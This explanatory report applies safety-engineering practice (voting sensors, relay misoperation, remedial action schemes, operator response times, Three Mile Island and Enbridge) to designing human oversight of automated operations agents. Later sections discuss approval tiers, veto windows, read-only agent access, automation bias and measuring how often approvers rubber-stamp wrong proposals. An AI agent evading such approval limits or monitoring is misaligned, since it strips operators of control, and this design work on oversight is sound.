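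A common arrangement has three sensors and trips when at least two of them show a high level. It fails if two sensors are broken. For any one pair, the chance that both have failed by time $t$ is about $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average over the year is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T(\lambda t)^2\,dt=\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}.$$

There are three pairs, so the total is $(\lambda T)^2=0.0004$, which is 25 times better than one sensor.

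This result assumes that the sensors fail independently. But the same residue can clog all three, and a technician who miscalibrates one may miscalibrate the others. The *beta-factor* model assumes that a share $\beta$ of failures disables every sensor at once:

$$\text{PFD}_{2\text{ of }3}\approx\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\beta=5\%$, the independent part is about 0.0004 and the common-cause part is 0.0005, so the 5% of failures with a common cause account for more than half of the risk. Adding sensors reduces only the independent part, but testing twice a year reduces both and lowers the total from about 0.0009 to 0.0003.

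The 5% may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended $\beta$ values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For process sensors, the value rose from 6% to 15%. At 15%, the probability that the three level sensors miss a dangerous level would be 0.0018, twice the earlier figure. The number of common-cause failures also varied widely between installations, so an average may not suit a particular plant.

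The calculation has to cover the whole chain, so *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) adds the failure probabilities of the sensors, the logic and the final elements, such as valves. If the tank has a single shutdown valve with a failure probability of 0.01, and the logic contributes 0.0001, the total is about 0.011. IEC 61508 ranks safety functions in four levels. By probability alone, the three sensors would qualify for level 3, the second highest, but the complete function only reaches level 1. If the tank gets dangerously full once in ten years, it will overflow about once in 900 years, and better sensors would hardly change that.

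Repairs can also leave a plant unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a pair of devices, either of which can stop the process alone. Hidden failures give the pair a 0.000026 probability of failing when needed. If technicians disconnect both devices for a month whenever one needs repair, and the plant keeps running, this adds 0.0015 to that probability, or 57 times as much. Shutting the plant down during the repair adds nothing, because the plant is then in its safe state.

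### The price of a false trip

A safety system can also shut down a healthy plant. Suppose each sensor wrongly signals a high level once in ten years and technicians correct the error within a day. If 5% of both kinds of failure affect all the sensors at once, the usual voting rules compare as follows:

| The system trips when | Chance of missing a danger | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals | 0.01 | Once in 10 years |
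| Either of two sensors signals | 0.0006 | Once in 5 years |
| Both of two sensors signal | 0.02 | Once in 200 years |
| Two of three sensors signal | 0.0009 | Once in 200 years |

With two sensors, the designer has to accept either more missed dangers or more needless trips. A third sensor avoids most of that trade-off, so plants often pay for one.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list three consequences of false activation: lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while operators restore the process. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, warns that starting up or shutting down a unit is significantly more hazardous than running it normally. J. J. Keller's *Startups, shutdowns, and other infrequent events* (2018) cites the agency's figure that incidents are five times as frequent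 during startups as during normal operation. Every false trip forces a shutdown and then a startup, so a designer who makes a system trip at the slightest sign of danger may make the plant less safe.

One remedy is to delay the trip if there is time. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes a steam plant at a British refinery, where losing steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns in the units that use it. Engineers simulated how quickly a disturbance would become dangerous and found that, with a delayed trip, the ordinary control system could recover from milder failures while the protection remained adequate.

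The delay before a trip has a firm upper limit. If a vessel would burst 60 seconds after a fault, and the sensor, logic and valve together need 20 seconds, the trip can wait for at most 40 seconds, less a safety margin. An engineer who delays a cloud alert until a second minute of bad readings rarely has such a limit, because no physical law determines how long a faulty payment service can run before it does serious harm.

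### Relays that trip too often

A protective relay makes a power line safe by disconnecting it. The surrounding grid has no equivalent safe state, because customers still need power and the current has to flow through other lines. This makes relays a closer precedent for cloud systems than a tank's shutdown valve, and grid companies have long records of relay errors.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, counts a *misoperation* when protection fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips unnecessarily. The misoperation rate is misoperations as a percentage of all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The most common causes were incorrect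 settings and relay failures.

Newer regional figures are similar. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* records 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, puts the Midwest's rate at nearly 6% in 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025. According to ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, NERC plans to publish its first annual in-depth report on misoperations at the end of 2026.

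Roughly 94% of relay operations are correct, whereas only 8.7% of the online shop's payment alerts were true. Relays have an easier task because a short circuit can raise the current to many times its normal value, far outside ordinary variation.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* finds that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation. This fits how engineers protect important lines. They often install two sets of relays, either of which can open the breaker. Like the tank's sensors, this arrangement rarely misses a fault but doubles the opportunities for a false trip. A single false trip usually does little harm, because engineers plan the grid to withstand the loss of any one line.

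A false trip is dangerous when it coincides with another problem. Of the 60 transmission disturbances in 2024 that were serious enough for NERC's event analysis, 34 involved a misoperation. The share across all disturbances is likely lower, because a disturbance is more likely to become serious if a relay makes it worse. Still, the average misoperation rate understates the harm, much as the average of $H$ can hide a rare disaster.

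A misoperation rate can also rise when conditions improve, because relays have fewer real faults to clear and the same number of false trips makes up a larger share of operations. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and repeated errors on equipment that owners had not yet corrected. But the number of operations also fell, which NERC attributes to causes such as better weather and tree-trimming.

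Owners have to investigate and correct their protection systems' mistakes. Under a version of the PRC-004 standard that Texas RE describes, the owner of a breaker has 120 days after certain operations to determine whether its protection misoperated. Once the cause is known, the owner has 60 days to plan a correction and consider whether its other protection systems have the same problem. If an engineer copied a wrong setting to 40 substations, creating a common-cause failure, this check gives the owner a chance to find the setting at the other 39 before it causes a trip there.

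### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

If the grid's frequency falls too far after a large power plant fails, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid may collapse within seconds. Load shedding prevents this by disconnecting customers in blocks. For example, relays might cut 500 MW of demand at one frequency and another 500 MW if the frequency keeps falling.

Load shedding has no safe state to aim for, and it harms people even when it works correctly. It is acceptable because the alternative is worse for everyone, including the customers it cuts off, and because operators can reconnect them later. Shedding load in steps also limits the harm, since relays cut the second block only if cutting the first was not enough.

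Designers of load shedding still have to predict what each action will do. If the solar panels in a suburb produce 30 MW while its residents use 20 MW, disconnecting the suburb at noon removes 10 MW of net supply and makes the shortage worse. Disconnecting it at night would help. Load shedding also can't correct every kind of disturbance, such as the high voltage in the Iberian blackout.

Data centres now cause the opposite problem. Many switch automatically to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage is abnormal. This protects each data centre's computers, but it is not safe for the grid if dozens do it at once, because the grid suddenly loses a large amount of demand. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped 3 GW of demand in seconds from PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. North America had two such drops of more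 than 1 GW in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2026). NERC has proposed mandatory standards for these customers.

### Testing what happens if the action is wrong

A *remedial action scheme* protects an area of the grid rather than one piece of equipment. In an example from NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), two lines connect a group of power plants to a region with many customers. Neither line can carry the plants' full output alone, so the scheme monitors both and reduces generation as soon as one fails. Without it, the plants might have to run below capacity all year in case a line failed.

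The standard for these schemes is PRC-012-2, which FERC, the US energy regulator, approved in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). The owner of a new scheme must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. NERC chose the coordinator because it can see how schemes with different owners affect one another and is less likely to have a stake in the result. The owner must resolve any reliability problem the review finds and get the coordinator's approval before putting the scheme into service.

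Every five years, planners must check that the scheme still works for the conditions it was designed for and doesn't interact badly with other protection. They also analyse two kinds of error:

- **The scheme acts when it shouldn't.** If any single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme, the grid must remain stable, without cascading failures, overloaded equipment or voltages outside their limits.
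- **The scheme fails to act when it should.** If any single component fails at the moment the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event.

Suppose the scheme in the example disconnects 800 MW of generation. For the first test, planners simulate losing that 800 MW by mistake while both lines are healthy. For the second, they simulate losing a line while part of the scheme, such as a communication link, is broken. Adding a second link helps with the second test, but if either link can trigger the scheme, it also adds another way to disconnect 800 MW by mistake. Because the scheme must pass both tests, the designer can't solve one problem by making the other worse.

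The coordinator can classify a scheme as "limited impact" if neither kind of error could cause or contribute to a cascade, a voltage collapse or similar instability. Such a scheme is exempt from the detailed single-component tests. Under the standard, schemes in an existing western category initially qualified as limited impact. That category covered schemes whose failure to operate would lead to the loss of less than 300 MW of demand and 1,000 MW of generation.

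Owners must test most schemes every six years, and limited-impact schemes every twelve. Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to help analyse whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether the action worked and whether it had harmful side effects. This analysis distinguishes correct actions from those that succeeded by luck, which many tests of operations agents fail to do.

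A scheme needs a new review if its logic or the conditions it monitors change. Lowering the power flow at which it becomes active from 500 MW to 450 MW does not require a review. But if someone connects a new group of customers partway along one of the two lines, the scheme has to monitor three lines, and the owner must submit the new design.

The single-component tests do not cover the case where two relays have the same wrong setting. Both can then misoperate although neither is broken, and wrong settings are among the leading causes of misoperations. The five-year evaluation and the analysis after each operation may catch such an error, but the analysis happens only after the scheme has misoperated on a live grid.

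### What carries over to software

The test for wrong action applies well to software because it doesn't depend on how the software decides. When the online shop is running at 85% of capacity, it can spare one of its ten servers but not two, so a script that can remove only one server passes the test even if its detector is always wrong. AWS's automatic failover would have failed a similar test in October 2025, because it left some applications without enough capacity.

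Regular testing also works for software. Suppose changes to the shop's software break its failover script about once every two years, and nobody notices until the next test. The chance that the script is broken when the shop needs it is 21% with yearly tests and about 0.5% with weekly tests. The tests have to cover the whole action, which GitHub's daily backup tests did not.

Cloud systems often have no equivalent of a plant's safe state. Shutting down an online shop prevents double charges, but it also causes the outage that the automation is meant to prevent. Some parts of a cloud system have a partial safe state. For example, a database can refuse new data while still answering queries, which protects its records but stops new orders. An operator can more readily let automation switch to this mode unattended than start a failover that may leave two databases with different records, because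 refusing new data leaves engineers nothing to reconcile later.

The failure-rate calculation is the hardest part to transfer. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes that each kind of failure occurs at a constant rate, which is reasonable for a sensor that fails at random. A learned detector, however, can miss the same unfamiliar fault every time, and its error rate can change suddenly when the shop releases new software. Passing last year's test again is therefore little evidence that the detector will catch next year's faults.

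Voting among diagnostic models helps less when they share errors. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong in more than 5%. Models trained on similar data may share even more errors. In the runs that Clark and colleagues describe, no agent identified the failing disk, so a vote would also have failed.

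Direct testing can replace the calculation only for modest targets. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults, it must catch about 3,000 representative faults in a row. For a target as strict as the reactor's 4.3 in a million, it would have to catch about 700,000. Each new version of the model requires a new test. Reactor designers calculate such figures from the failure rates of individual parts and the way the parts connect, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

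### Learned models inside or beside a safety function

How much this matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. If a learned model can block a trip, its mistakes directly weaken the protection. For example, if it wrongly blocks 1% of necessary trips at the storage tank, the chance that the protection fails rises from 0.011 to about 0.021.

A model that can only add trips does not weaken the protection in this way, but it can cause needless shutdowns. One false trip a year would be about 200 times the false-trip rate of the three voting sensors, and each would put the plant through another hazardous startup.

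A safer role is to check the safety equipment without being able to operate it. A monitor could do this by comparing each reading with the others, as *OperAItor* does. Suppose the monitor finds 90% of a level sensor's dangerous failures, and a technician repairs each one within a day. Then only 0.002 failures a year stay hidden until the annual test, and the chance that a single sensor misses a dangerous level falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. If the monitor stops working, the chance returns to 0.01. If it raises a false alarm, a technician inspects a healthy sensor while the plant keeps running.

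## What a human approver adds

Plant engineers give every part of a safety system a response time and a failure rate, and they can do the same for a person who approves corrective actions. The approver adds the delay $T$ used in the rule for acting or asking, and lets through a share $m$ of the wrong actions. The earlier examples used ten minutes for $T$ and 30% for $m$, but both depend on the approver's workload, training and information.

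### How long a person needs

US nuclear regulators took up this question in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, reactors then relied on operators to respond to certain failures. In some designs, operators had to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe break, and the time this took depended on the size of the break.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets the minimum time a designer must allow before relying on an operator to act. If the action is needed sooner, the designer must automate it or change the system. The times include conservative margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. For a single action, they are about 7 minutes after a fairly common disturbance, 14 after an infrequent one and 26 after the rarest and most severe,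 presumably because operators recognise common disturbances sooner. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant validates and tracks these times.

The same reasoning works for any process. A person can protect it only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{effect}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose a storage tank overflows 25 minutes after its high-level alarm. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to close a valve, and the flow stops a minute later. The response takes 19 minutes in total, so the operator can prevent the overflow. If the company then fills the tank 50% faster, the tank overflows about 17 minutes after the alarm, before the same operator can stop the flow.

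Safety analysts in process plants commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm, a written procedure and enough time to respond still fails one time in ten. At that rate, the tank in the earlier example would overflow about once in 100 years with only an alarm and an operator, compared with about once in 900 years with its automatic shutdown system.

An average response time can also hide many late responses. *Safety-related operator actions* therefore proposed a model that predicts the whole distribution of operators' response times. If engineers' response times follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution with a mean of 7 minutes and a median of 5, about 20% of responses take longer than 10 minutes and about 5% take longer than 20. The average is good enough for a decision when payments are slow, because each extra minute costs about the same. It is not enough when a vessel will burst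 after 10 minutes, because about 20% of responses would come too late.

### Taking over from automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the easy parts and leave people to watch the machine and take over the hardest cases when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they seldom use. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check that decision in real time.

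A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments measured this trade-off. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall further. The link to worse performance was strongest (−0.90) where automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action, but that figure comes from only two experiments. Most of the studies used students as participants.

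Experts may do better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance after a failure, and it improved their grasp of the situation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. It is therefore unclear which result applies to on-call cloud engineers, who are experts like the crews but few of whom train in a simulator.

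These experiments measure how well people take over a task, but an approver has to spot a bad proposal. Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, is closer to the approver's job. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. All the students could see the same gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid didn't report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when these contradicted reliable gauges and their own training.

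Following a wrong instruction corresponds to $m$. Missing an event corresponds to the separate risk that an engineer stops looking for faults the agent hasn't reported. Both figures come from students in a laboratory, so neither applies directly to engineers who know their own system. But Palcuie saw a similar effect at Anthropic, where new colleagues tended to believe Claude's mistaken diagnosis of a lost cache.

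### When approval becomes routine

The quality of a review also depends on how many decisions arrive at once. ISA-18.2, a widely used industrial standard, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood for one operator. If each alarm takes two minutes to understand, ten take 20 minutes. The backlog grows until the alarms stop, so the operator has to skip some or guess.

Routine makes approvers less careful even without a flood, and as the agent improves, they get less practice at rejecting proposals. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time and an engineer spends five minutes on each proposal. If the engineer misses 30% of wrong actions ($m=0.3$), catching one takes about 12 hours of review on average. This is worthwhile if a wrong action does $50,000 of damage, but not if it does $500. Most engineers will start to skim without doing this calculation, which raises $m$ for dangerous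 proposals too.

Slides for a talk at a 2026 conference of the computing association USENIX go further and state that a human in the loop doesn't work because "people rubber-stamp AI suggestions". This is a practitioner's judgment rather than a measured rate, so an operator who relies on approval should measure $m$ for the engineers who will give it.

One way to estimate $m$, the share of wrong proposals that engineers approve, is to mix deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and block them from running. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If engineers approve 6 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of $m$ is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. With 30 of 100, the interval narrows to 21% to 40%. Planted errors also make bad proposals more common than usual and may keep engineers more alert, so the true $m$ could be higher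 once the test ends.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that carried away its heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Within minutes, emergency pumps correctly started automatically and began to replace the lost water.

The operators cut the flow back. A light on their panel showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, and they took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument showed a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor, although the reactor was losing water. They had been trained not to overfill the system. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, which made the few useful readings harder to find. About half the core eventually melted.

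The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Their ability to turn off the pumps made the accident worse, but they would have needed that ability if a pump had started by mistake. A design can keep this control but restrict it, for instance by letting operators stop emergency cooling only when two independent measurements show that the reactor has enough water.

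### Seventeen hours at Enbridge

People who misread an alarm can also restart equipment that should stay off. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes what the control room in Edmonton did over the next 17 hours.

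The pipe broke at 5:58 PM, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared at once, and within five minutes another came from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. The software's analyst attributed that alarm to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. When the flow stopped, there was no imbalance left to measure, so the alarm cleared by itself. This reassured the staff. The next shift's operator heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms.

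At 4:04 AM, that operator restarted the line. The leak alarm returned within eight minutes, and the pressure beyond Marshall stayed near zero. Company procedure required operators to shut the line down if they couldn't clear a column separation within ten minutes. Instead, the shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. A colleague had pointed out a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the shift lead used it to estimate that the bubble would close in about 20 minutes. The pumps ran for an hour. Oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the start.

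The on-call supervisor then asked whether the alarms meant a leak or a column separation. The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable when a bubble was present. The supervisor approved a second start, which ran for about half an hour from 7:20 AM. Afterwards, the operator told staff at the terminal that "to me it looks like a leak". The terminal's operator had already raised the same concern, and the analyst had dismissed it.

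A regional manager later advised against sending someone to walk along the pipe, reasoning that nobody had phoned to report a smell, although residents had been calling the local emergency number since the previous evening. He or she also agreed to a third start. At 11:17 AM, before that start, a gas company worker phoned Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing valves within five minutes. The two earlier restarts had pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill.

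At least five people considered the evidence before the second restart, but their judgments weren't independent because most relied on the analyst's explanation. The NTSB blamed inadequate training in the control room, among other organisational failures.

The staff also had reason to doubt the alarms. Pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz says in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false, and the same line had experienced three column separations in the previous 12 months. But even a 1% chance of a leak was too high for a restart. By 2012, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. If the restarts caused 81% of that cost, in line with their share of the spilled oil, restarting with a 1% chance of a leak had an expected cost of about $6 million, far more than the cost of sending someone to look at the pipe.

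A device could have enforced the ten-minute limit without diagnosing the problem. Ten minutes at 396,000 gallons an hour puts 66,000 gallons into the line. If the device had also blocked another start until someone had inspected the pipe, about 600,000 gallons less would have spilled. It would also have stopped deliveries during some harmless column separations, but that is acceptable when a stopped pipeline is close to a safe state.

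### People who stopped the wrong action

People have also fixed problems caused by automation. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers ended customers' connection errors by switching off automatic failover, 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring first detected the failing health checks.

In aviation, two crews faced the same fault on successive days. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX indicated that the nose was too high. Software designed to correct this repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor the software was using and flew on by hand. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but the crew didn't switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

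A manual override saved the first flight, but the second shows how much depended on who was in the cockpit. The aircraft's designers had counted on pilots to recognise the fault quickly. An operator who relies on an engineer to stop a runaway script makes the same assumption, and can test it by starting a harmless runaway script during a drill and timing how long the engineer takes to stop it.

In both cases, people interrupted an action that had already started. It is harder to find examples of someone refusing a bad action beforehand, partly because there is no outage to investigate. Incident reports therefore understate what approvers prevent. They also leave out the good actions approvers rejected. A company can measure both by recording every refusal and later checking, from telemetry or in a replica, what the action would have done.

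### Evidence that a reviewer can check

An approver who sees only "Restart the payment service?" and a button has little information on which to base a decision. AWS recommends that each request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has already done. The approver can then notice, for example, that the agent never checked the payment database's disk.

More explanation doesn't always help. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components. The benefit did not appear in their third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure itself. Operations agents more closely resemble the automation in that experiment, so an operator should test whether a clearer display lowers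 $m$.

At Amazon's Kiro team, which runs an AI coding assistant, an agent investigates incidents and an engineer decides what to do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's answers were stopping halfway. An agent checked the competing explanations, narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, and posted its diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read the result and chose the next step by typing one sentence.

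The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. The high share of reads is weak evidence of safety by itself, because an investigation with 200 calls would still include about six writes, and one bad write can cause harm. The read-only restriction on the accounts is the stronger protection. Engineers also review the playbooks that the agent drafts after unfamiliar incidents, since a mistake in a playbook could lead to errors in every later investigation.

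This arrangement keeps the human approver but cuts the delay, because the engineer reads a finished brief instead of searching dozens of accounts at night. However, the agent chose which evidence to put in the brief, and an engineer who reads only the conclusion may approve whatever the agent recommends. Each claim links to the query behind it, so the engineer can check the most important claim in about a minute. On difficult judgments, the agent also consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree, but this doesn't catch errors the models share.

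CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent record of every action, including the data the agent used, the model version, the policies in force, the explanations the agent rejected and the outcome. The rejected explanations are especially useful to a reviewer. If the Enbridge analyst had been required to write down why a leak was impossible, he or she would have struggled to explain the missing oil.

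### Which actions need approval

If engineers must approve everything, they have little attention left for the dangerous actions. AWS suggests sorting actions into three classes by impact and reversibility: those the agent carries out, those it carries out and notifies someone about, and those that wait for approval. In the online shop, clearing a cache could go in the first class and restarting one of six replicas in the second. Restarting the payment database would need approval.

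As with permissions, the system must enforce these classes outside the agent. The classes must also account for repetition. Restarting one replica is a small action, but restarting six in a row takes down the service.

Approval of a lasting repair can be part of the ordinary software process. In one design from AWS, an agent proposes the correction as a code change, a developer reviews it, and the release system installs it. The developer sees exactly what will change, and the usual tests can run first. This suits a bug that a mitigation has already contained, but it is too slow for an outage in progress.

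A veto window is an intermediate option. The action runs after a few minutes unless an engineer stops it, or at once if the engineer approves it. Take the earlier figures again: a 90% chance that the action is right, a harm of 500 if it is wrong, a loss of 2 per minute and $m=0.3$. Suppose that during the day an engineer answers within three minutes 80% of the time and otherwise after an hour. At night, the engineer answers within three minutes only 10% of the time. With a five-minute window, the expected losses are:

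| Time of day | Act at once | Veto window | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 29 | 42 |
| Night | 50 | 55 | 114 |

During the day, the veto window is the best choice, because it uses the engineer's judgment without ever waiting an hour for it. At night, it mostly delays the action. A company could use veto windows during office hours and let the same action run immediately at night, if it has capped the harm the action can do.

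A veto window is unsuitable for deleting data or sending money, where an unanswered request should expire. AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, so the system doesn't wait forever. The safe default depends on the process. A pipeline with a leak alarm should stay shut, while a reactor's emergency cooling should keep running.

Approvers also need practice handling incidents themselves, because an engineer who has only ever approved the agent's fixes will struggle when the agent is down. Teams can have engineers diagnose some incidents before they see the agent's answer, which keeps up their skills and shows how often they and the agent disagree. Teams can also rehearse switching the automation off.

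### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include, under Annex III, AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

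Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action, so an unattended action can comply if people can monitor and stop it. But a stop button is of little use when an action finishes in two seconds, so the system's designer has to show that oversight works in some other way, such as through limits set in advance.

Companies now have until 2 December 2027, rather than 2 August 2026, to prepare for the AI Act's duties for systems listed in Annex III. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The delay comes from an amending law, the "AI Omnibus", which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

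The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system doesn't qualify if its only use is for efficiency, automation or convenience unrelated to safety. It does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider sells it as an efficiency tool. An agent that controls the pumps of a city's water supply would probably qualify, because a wrong action could leave a hospital without water, while one that restarts an online shop's payment service probably would not.

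In the United States, the main guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in, and returning to non-AI control if the model's performance falls too low.

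CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that operators may lose the skills they would need if the AI failed, and that false alarms add to their workload and can cause further mistakes. They recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses.

A 2022 US rule requires operators of new and substantially replaced large pipelines to close the valves around a rupture as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying it. The valves can be automatic or remote-controlled, so a person can still make the decision if they act quickly enough. The 30 minutes begin only when the operator has identified the rupture, although the rule also requires procedures for identifying ruptures promptly. Enbridge's staff would easily have met this limit in 2010 even though they took more than 17 hours to recognise the rupture, because they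 began closing valves within five minutes of the call that alerted them.

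## What automatic correction has achieved in service and in tests

An operator can show that an unattended action helped a system only by comparing the result with what would have happened without the action. Companies often publish the number of incidents their software has resolved, but they rarely publish this comparison.

### Restarting switches at Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, began repairing its network switches automatically in the 2010s. A central program monitors each device and acts when a regular signal goes missing or a setting is inconsistent. It can restart one network port, restart the whole device, or wipe and restore the device's storage. If the repair fails, the program opens a ticket for a technician. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, by Meza, Xu and colleagues, reports the program's results for one month in spring 2018.

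| Device | Faults repaired automatically | Average wait before repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch (connects one rack of servers) | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.9 seconds |
| Fabric switch (connects rack switches) | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.5 seconds |
| Core device (connects data centres) | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

The share is lower for core devices because many of them run other companies' software, which doesn't work with the repair program.

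Most of these faults were simple. In half of the repairs, the program turned an unresponsive port off and on again, and in another 32% it restarted the service that backs up a device's settings. In a further 8.5%, it only collected details of a broken fan or unresponsive device and passed them to a technician. Meza and colleagues count these cases as automatic repairs, so the percentages in the table may include some faults that a person fixed.

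Engineers had given most switch faults a low priority, and the repairs waited for days. A person would have had enough time to approve each repair. The program therefore mainly saved labour on these switches, although speed mattered more for the core devices.

It is harder to tell how much the repairs helped Facebook's users. The company's older network design, in which unresponsive devices had to be restarted by hand, had 2.8 times as many incidents as the newer one. But the newer design also used simpler switches and different connections, so the repair program can't account for the whole difference. Facebook also changed how it carried out repairs. Before 2014, technicians often worked on devices that were still carrying traffic. Moving the traffic away first limited the harm a failed repair could do.

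### Experiments on failing machines

Microsoft ran an experiment to make the missing comparison. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that began working in the Azure cloud in June 2019. Each physical machine in Azure hosts several virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. Narya uses disk errors, memory faults and other telemetry to predict which physical machines will soon fail, and acts before they do.

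Before Narya took such action, a model once gave a machine a 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and the machine crashed 31 hours later, taking 17 virtual machines offline for more than an hour.

Azure originally responded to such a warning with a fixed sequence of steps. It kept new customers off the machine, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, forced out any that remained and sent the machine for repair. It usually moved customers by *live migration*, which copies a running virtual machine to another host with only a brief pause. Forcing them out interrupted their work. Because every flagged machine got the same treatment, Microsoft couldn't tell whether a different action, or none, would have been better.

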